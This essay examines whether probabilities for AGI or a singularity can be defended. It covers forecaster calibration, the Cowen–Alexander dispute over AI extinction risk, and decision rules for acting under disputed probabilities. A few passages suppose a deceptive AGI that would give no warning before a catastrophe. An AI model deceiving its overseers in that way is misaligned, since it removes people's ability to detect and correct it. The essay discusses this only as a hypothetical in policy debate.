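Calibrated forecasters should rarely make very large changes to their forecasts. Suppose they give many events a 5 percent chance and later raise some of them to 50 percent. Half of those should happen. If forecasters raised more than one in ten events to 50 percent, more than 5 percent of all the events would happen, and the first forecasts would have been too low. In general, a probability that starts at *p* should rise to *q* or above no more than *p*/*q* of the time.

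A forecaster who expected AGI in about 50 years might have given it a 5 percent chance within ten. If her median estimate were only five years away five years later, she would give the same date a 50 percent chance. She should expect a rise this large at most one time in ten. Such a rise is unusual but not unreasonable, so a single case can't show whether forecasts are unstable. If Metaculus forecasts on many long-range questions rose this far and then fell again, that would be good evidence of instability.

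Some of the evidence suggests that forecasters learn. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI, so people with similar opinions should have moved their dates earlier, and Metaculus forecasters did. Ord also reports that since 2023, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for the automation of remote work later, while Erdil has moved his earlier. Two people whose forecasts start far apart should converge if they respond to the same evidence, but they could also converge without learning, since people who start with extreme guesses are likely to give less extreme ones the next time.

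The people who forecast on Metaculus may also have changed. As AI drew more attention, the question probably attracted newcomers who already expected AGI soon. The average forecast date would then move earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

Whatever the cause, the change matters much more for dates than for Nielsen's question. Someone who planned a career in 2020 around a 50-year wait would have had to plan again by 2025. But a median of 50 years and a median of 5 both imply at least a 50 percent chance of AGI within a hundred years. AGI is only the first of Nielsen's steps toward a singularity, but both forecasts put that step well above the 10 percent he considered reasonable for a skeptic.

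### Ranking, calibration and stable numbers

A forecaster can rank events correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. If Tetlock's proliferation specialists had halved all their probabilities, they would have given an average of 36 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and less than 5 percent to the rest. They could still have told a government which countries to watch, but not how much to spend preparing for a new nuclear power.

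There is fairly good evidence, from both technology and politics, that people can rank distant events by likelihood. It is strongest where forecasters can follow a trend or an existing weapons program. Someone who thinks singularity forecasts are premature can accept this evidence and agree that thinking machines are more likely than human hibernation, because she objects to assigning a number such as 20 percent.

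Defending a probability for a singularity requires evidence of calibration on similar questions, and the available evidence suggests corrections in opposite directions. Kahn and Wiener's probabilities for dramatic innovations were about twice as high as they should have been, while the 2022 forecasters' probabilities for AI milestones were much too low. A singularity is both a dramatic innovation and an AI milestone, so it isn't clear whether someone who feels 20 percent confident should say 10 or 40 percent. Tetlock's forecasters needed little correction, but their questions concerned much slower changes.

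Both tests assume that a person has a number to check. A researcher who would say 2047 or 2116 depending on the wording may not have one, just as Aaronson didn't when he said "a few thousand years" as a game. This makes it hard to infer an exact probability from a skeptic's remark. But unstable answers can still rule out some probabilities. Even the researchers who were asked about occupations in 2023 collectively gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do all of them by 2037. Neither wording produced anything close to the tiny probability that Nielsen attributed to people who call the whole idea nonsense.

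## How each side reads the other, and how to act without an agreed number

Forecasters' records are too mixed to settle whether anyone should give a probability for a singularity. People who refuse to give a number act as if a singularity won't happen, so forecasters suspect they privately consider it very unlikely. Skeptics suspect that forecasters are claiming knowledge they don't have, making guesses look exact, or choosing figures to alarm people. Some skeptics also doubt that forecasters believe their own numbers.

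| Reading | When it is fair | When it is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who gives no number secretly thinks the event unlikely | Her plans make sense only if it is unlikely | Her plans would make sense even if it were likely |
| Someone who gives a number claims to know a lot | She presents it as a finding and doesn't say how easily it could change | She calls it a guess and shows how she arrived at it |
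| The number is too precise | A decision depends on a difference she can't defend, such as 20 percent instead of 25 | The decision would be the same anywhere in a wide range |
| The number is there to persuade | She quotes the figure that suits her and leaves out others that are just as good | She also reports figures that go against her |
| Someone who gives a high number doesn't believe it | She passes up something cheap that would clearly pay if she were right | Nothing of the kind is available, or it would barely pay |

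### Cowen and Alexander

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay about AI on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press later reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen wrote that hardly any living American has experienced radical technological change, and that AI was about to change that. He thought nobody could predict AI's longer-term effects, just as nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring.

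He therefore refused to argue on the terms of people who predicted a high risk of extinction. He recommended "radical agnosticism," in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He thought people who study the risk grow more worried the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to see how a changed society would hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge."

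Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defined the fallacy as inferring from complete uncertainty that everything will be fine. He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three versions.

One version starts from the fact that things rarely kill all of humanity, and concludes that without strong evidence we should keep the probability very low. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The fact that no such ship had ever killed anyone would reassure nobody. He added that the frequency depends on which past events we use for comparison. By his count, people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture without dying out, but more intelligent species have replaced their human or prehuman ancestors about a dozen times, and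 wiped them out every time.

In Alexander's next version, extinction has a probability of 1 percent because it is only one of a hundred possible futures. He listed things the aliens might want, from uranium to converts, and pointed out that anyone could make an attack look less likely by adding to the list. The same partition dependence affects Nielsen's chain of steps.

In the last version, anything unproven gets a probability of zero. Alexander compared this to doctors who told the public there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. They had found no studies on the question, so they also had no evidence that it couldn't.

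Alexander put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33 percent and asked Cowen for his own number. Cowen had called extinction "a distant possibility," and Alexander suspected that the phrase let Cowen acknowledge the risk and dismiss it at the same time.

In a short reply on Marginal Revolution, Cowen called the post "a gross misrepresentation." He said Alexander had ignored his arguments about China and his critical point, that AI development was going ahead anyway. He also complained that Alexander had not considered Knight's idea of uncertainty, or that people may have to see more progress before they can make AI safer. Alexander replied again, and mentioned in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that part of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood the original essay.

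Cowen is right to reject the main charge, that he inferred from uncertainty that AI would be safe. He argued that the calm was ending whatever anyone did, so no one could choose "ongoing stasis", and that people who held back might go through the upheaval without gaining anything. He also supported work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and had funded some of it. Alexander quoted Cowen's essay at length but left out these passages.

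The starship analogy even supports Cowen's argument. If nobody can turn the ship away, the probability that it is hostile is irrelevant to whether to let it come. But that probability matters a great deal for how much to spend on defenses, and Cowen did not say how much alignment work he wanted.

He also made a prediction that is inconsistent with his agnosticism. He wrote that the good from AI would "considerably outweigh the bad," though he said in the same essay that no one is good at forecasting the effects of radical new technologies. He could answer that people can foresee the general direction of history without foreseeing the details. But extinction is a general outcome too, since it could come about in many ways.

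The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*. He thought that most outcomes are terrible once the most powerful intelligence is no longer human, so one can reject most of the details in any particular story and still expect a bad result. If there are 100 equally likely scenarios, the probability of extinction is 30 percent if humanity dies out in 30 of them and 1 percent if it dies out in only one. "All specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" is true in both cases, so it can't be a reason to prefer the lower figure.

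One of Mowshowitz's readers remarked that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Alexander accepted a similar rule, writing that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic," should give it 50 percent. This rule has the same weakness as the argument about the hundred futures, because "extinction or no extinction" is also just a list of possibilities, with two entries. But Alexander doesn't apply it to AI. In his later defense of probabilities on Astral Codex Ten, he says people know quite a lot about the question, including that the world has lasted for eons and that most technologies don't destroy it.

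### Refusing a number without assuming one

People who say that no probability can be given for an event cannot then rely on it being unlikely. A reader can check an argument for this mistake by asking whether each step would still hold if the event were likely. Cowen's claim that nobody can stop AI would be just as true if AI were very dangerous. But his advice to take the plunge assumes that extinction is less than 90 percent likely, because at that probability even a slim chance of delaying AI would be worth a lot of effort.

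*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fails this test more clearly. It argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and that attention to existential risk distracts from harms we can already observe. The first claim may be right, but an event can still happen even if we dismiss forecasts of it. If the risk were large, attention to it would hardly be a distraction.

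Toby Ord warned against the same mistake in his 2026 essay for Forethought. He expects that when government ministers hear that experts can't say when transformative AI will arrive, many will choose whichever date they like within the credible range. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also find that outcome credible.

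Ord's mayor has a figure of 20 percent from experts, and someone who thinks long-range forecasts are premature would say that nobody has such a figure for AI. But the mayor still couldn't assume the chance was zero without that figure. Ord's point requires only a credible possibility, though it remains open how likely something must be to count as credible.

Thinking it premature to forecast AGI is also no reason to think it premature to prepare for it, though the two views are easy to confuse. Ord quotes Helen Toner's description of what people meant by long timelines before ChatGPT. They saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, if it came this century at all, so they considered it premature to do any work on controlling it. That conclusion depends on a forecast of a long wait, which someone who thinks nobody can forecast AGI doesn't have.

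Forecasters can misread people who carry on as usual, though, because some of those people may see nothing useful to do. Carrying on as usual counts against a person only if she explains it by saying, in effect, that there is nothing to worry about.

### What should come with a number

People who give a number should be able to say what would change it and how much depends on it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a good example. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from the measurements, so it was clear what would change the figure, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

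Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They think this because it rests on assumptions that researchers can check, such as whether a company would give important powers to a system that takes commands too literally. They contrast it with the risk of nuclear war in the next decade, where more observation probably won't resolve much of the uncertainty. If they are right, anyone who assigns a probability to catastrophic misalignment should be able to name results that would raise or lower that probability a great deal.

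Alexander's own estimates show why this is useful. In March 2023 he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, and in his later defense of probabilities he put the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20 percent. Only the later figure has a deadline, which may explain part of the difference. He may also have learned something, or given rough answers to slightly different questions. Readers of the two posts can't tell which, so they don't know what to learn from the drop.

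The drop wouldn't matter for many decisions. Someone who thinks that even a 1 percent risk of extinction justifies a large research program can use either figure. But if a policy would be justified only at 25 percent or more, the decision depends on a difference that Alexander hasn't explained.

A New York Times essay from the same month used a probability as if it settled a policy question. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin reported that half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 10 percent or more. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Most people would refuse, so the comparison seems to show that society should hold AI back.

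This argument depends little on the 10 percent figure. People would also refuse to board if the engineers said 1 percent, because they can stay home at almost no risk. The comparison works only if society can also opt out at almost no risk, and Cowen concluded in his essay that it can't. He may be wrong, but the researchers' estimate isn't evidence of that. Their estimate also came from the survey in which asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the expected date of full automation by about a century, so it is hardly comparable to an engineer's.

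Alexander defends quoting experts' probabilities by comparing a citation of Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent to saying that climatologists believe global warming is real. In both cases the speaker is pointing to arguments that persuaded someone who knows the subject. This is fair when the experts mostly agree, as climatologists do. But the AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely, so quoting only one expert means choosing which arguments to point to.

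### Should worried people bet against the market?

Cowen has also used forecasters' own method against them, by inferring what they believe from what they do. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should be buying put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and one with a price far below today's is cheap and pays only in a crash.

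The science writer Tom Chivers had explained why he wasn't betting against the market. He thought AI would most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make the bet terrible, and that it might kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen replied that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. Cowen thought that in most bad scenarios, the catastrophe would become visible while the owner could still cash in. He suspected that few people who worry about AI buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

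Whether this is fair depends on the probability the worrier assigns. Suppose a woman gives an AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance over the next 20 years, or about 0.5 percent a year, and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a market crash while money was still useful. Suppose also that puts would pay 20 times their cost in that crash and are otherwise fairly priced. Her fear of AI then adds only about 5 cents to the expected payout of each dollar she spends on puts. The markup sellers usually charge for this kind of insurance could easily cancel that gain. If she gave the catastrophe an even chance within five years, her fear would add about $1.30 per dollar, and it would be much harder to explain why she hadn't bought any puts.

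Some people worried about AI have told Cowen that there would be no market crash to profit from, because a deceptive AGI would take everyone by surprise. He replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they were predicting that neither events nor further argument would persuade even a few more investors, which he took as a sign of a weak argument. His objection doesn't refute them, because a danger can be real without giving any warning. But they may be unable to say what evidence, short of a catastrophe, would raise or lower their probability.

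### Planning for the worst probability

People who disagree about the probability, or who refuse to give one, still have to choose what to do. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a rule for someone who has an imprecise credence. She calculates each option's expected value under every probability she considers possible, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

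Suppose a government can spend a sum either on preparing for a singularity or on schools, and its advisers think the probability of a singularity could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The values below are invented.

| Option | Value if it happens | Value if it doesn't | Expected value at 10 percent | Expected value at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 60 | 20 | 24 | 52 |
| Schools | 0 | 50 | 45 | 10 |

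The lowest expected value is 24 for preparing and 10 for schools, so the rule favors preparing. A government with an exact credence would prepare only if it put the probability above one third, but the advisers could apply the rule without agreeing on whether the probability was that high.

Nate Soares, the critic of Carlsmith's estimate, rejected this rule in a series of posts in 2014. He argued that people still have to choose, whatever they call their uncertainty. He also objected that the rule makes a person care only about the least favorable probability, even though she thinks it no more likely to be right than the others. Soares accepted that people should expect surprises and should often widen their error bars, but he thought they could do that with ordinary probabilities.

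The example supports him, because applying the rule means judging preparation as if the probability were 10 percent and schools as if it were 80. Using different probabilities for the two options would make sense if an enemy could set the probability after seeing the government's choice, but nobody can do that with a singularity. The rule is easier to defend as caution for officials who would have to answer to the public if the worst happened.

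The result also depends on the ends of the range. If the advisers lowered the top from 80 to 50 percent, the lowest value for schools would rise to 25, and the rule would favor schools. So even without agreeing on one probability, the advisers have to agree on whether a probability above 52 percent is possible.

Under total ignorance, the rule may give no answer. Cowen thinks AI could help people deal with other existential risks. If a committee can't rule out either that AI will certainly kill everyone or that everyone will certainly die of something else without it, then building AI and not building it have the same worst case. The committee has to rule out some of these possibilities before the rule can help.

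### Plans that work in many futures

Another approach is to look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future worth considering, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In this invented example, each plan gets a score out of 10, and 4 is tolerable.

| Plan | AI spreads slowly, like electricity | AI progress stalls | Superintelligence arrives with warning | Superintelligence arrives without warning |
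|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful models | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Release them widely | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Build defenses and keep restrictions ready | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

If planners consider only the first three futures, building defenses is the only plan that is tolerable in all of them. Once they add the fourth, no plan is tolerable in every future. They could drop the fourth future as too unlikely, accept a lower score in it, or give up some safety in the others. Each choice requires an opinion about how likely the fourth future is, though a rough one may be enough. Planners already make such judgments when they write the list, since they leave out events they consider too unlikely, such as the arrival of an alien starship.

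Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the usual method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. They object to the probabilities, and they point out that nobody knows the consequences of the policies either, including whether a given restriction would make catastrophe more or less likely. They want policymakers to prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

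They don't expect a compromise to work, because some measures that protect against one danger increase another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence. But it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

Their alternative is resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent and recover from harm. They sort the measures into four groups:

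- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building up knowledge and skill, for example through research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government
- preparing direct defenses, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, by promoting competition and the release of open models

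Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. They are probably right that people with very different forecasts can support these policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes their view of AI as deeply wrong but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that AI's abnormal power makes it all the more important not to slow down defenses.

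But a government can regret where it spent its money even if every project did some good. A million dollars for local newspapers is a million that doesn't go to research on controlling superintelligence. To divide a budget between them, officials need at least a rough idea of how likely each danger is.

### Waiting for a warning

Governments could also decide now what they will do if certain signs appear. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Ord is less hopeful about waiting, because he thinks the uncertainty probably won't go away until transformative AI is almost here, when it will be too late for anything but hasty and blunt measures.

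Suppose that a disaster would cost 100, and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent it completely if the government took it in time. It can pay now or wait for a sign. If *p* is the probability of the disaster and *s* the chance that the sign would come early enough, waiting has an expected cost of

*p* × [10*s* + 100(1 − *s*)].

| Chance that the sign comes in time | Waiting is cheaper if the probability of disaster is below |
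|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent |

If there is a reliable warning sign, people who put the probability of disaster at 5 percent and people who put it at 50 percent can agree to wait for the sign. They then need to agree on how reliable it is, which may be easier than agreeing on the probability because they can study how earlier warnings worked. Cowen's visible catastrophes and the worriers' deceptive AGI are at opposite ends of this table.

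The calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that people will recognize the sign and act on it. Yudkowsky said in advance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a warning, but people still disagree about what Alpöge and Claude's proof indicates. A warning is therefore much more useful if a government has decided beforehand what action it will take in response.

### Resilience and Ord's portfolio

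Ord keeps the probabilities and tries to plan for the whole distribution. He notes that Kokotajlo's distribution gives transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current presidential term and 35 percent in the next. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be unprepared in almost two cases out of three. Ord recommends a portfolio of work, some of it useful if transformative AI comes soon and some only if it comes late.

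He wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival, and to give it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk are betting too heavily on it. By 2035 the leading companies, the main technology and the government may all be different, so plans that depend on today's circumstances could be useless. Export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China might by then have helped China build a better chip industry.

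Long projects such as founding a research field would have time to produce results by then. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, so he thinks a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, it would keep a little less than half. If the book were three times as valuable as the author's best short project, it would still be the better choice under either forecast.

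Much of what Ord recommends would fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's first three groups, but the fourth is harder to reconcile with his approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, yet they recommend that policymakers cautiously promote such releases for now. Suppose the releases would bring a benefit of 1 if AI remains an ordinary technology and do harm of 50 if it doesn't. They would be worthwhile only if the probability of the bad case were below about 2 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give such figures, but their advice suggests that they consider the risk fairly small. If that is their reason, they have implied an upper limit on a probability that they say nobody can estimate.

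They have another reason, which doesn't depend on the probability in the same way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The restrictions were eventually rolled back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also think restrictions on AI can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because open models are months behind the best closed ones.

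This puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so a government can leave AI alone without first showing that it is safe. But the argument for resilience is most convincing for harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as the computer worms Kapoor and Narayanan cite, and no society can recover from extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, and how strong the justification has to be surely depends partly on how likely the harm is.

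Uncertainty alone doesn't favor either restraint or speed. Cowen used it to argue that the United States should go ahead and extend its lead. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, from the newsletter AI Prospects, starts from a similar premise, that the uncertainties about AI will last, but concludes that trying to dominate is risky and that rivals have reason to cooperate. To choose between these policies, a government would have to judge whether a rival would keep an agreement and how much a lead would be worth. Both are also uncertain, but they concern the next few years, so forecasters can build a track record on them.
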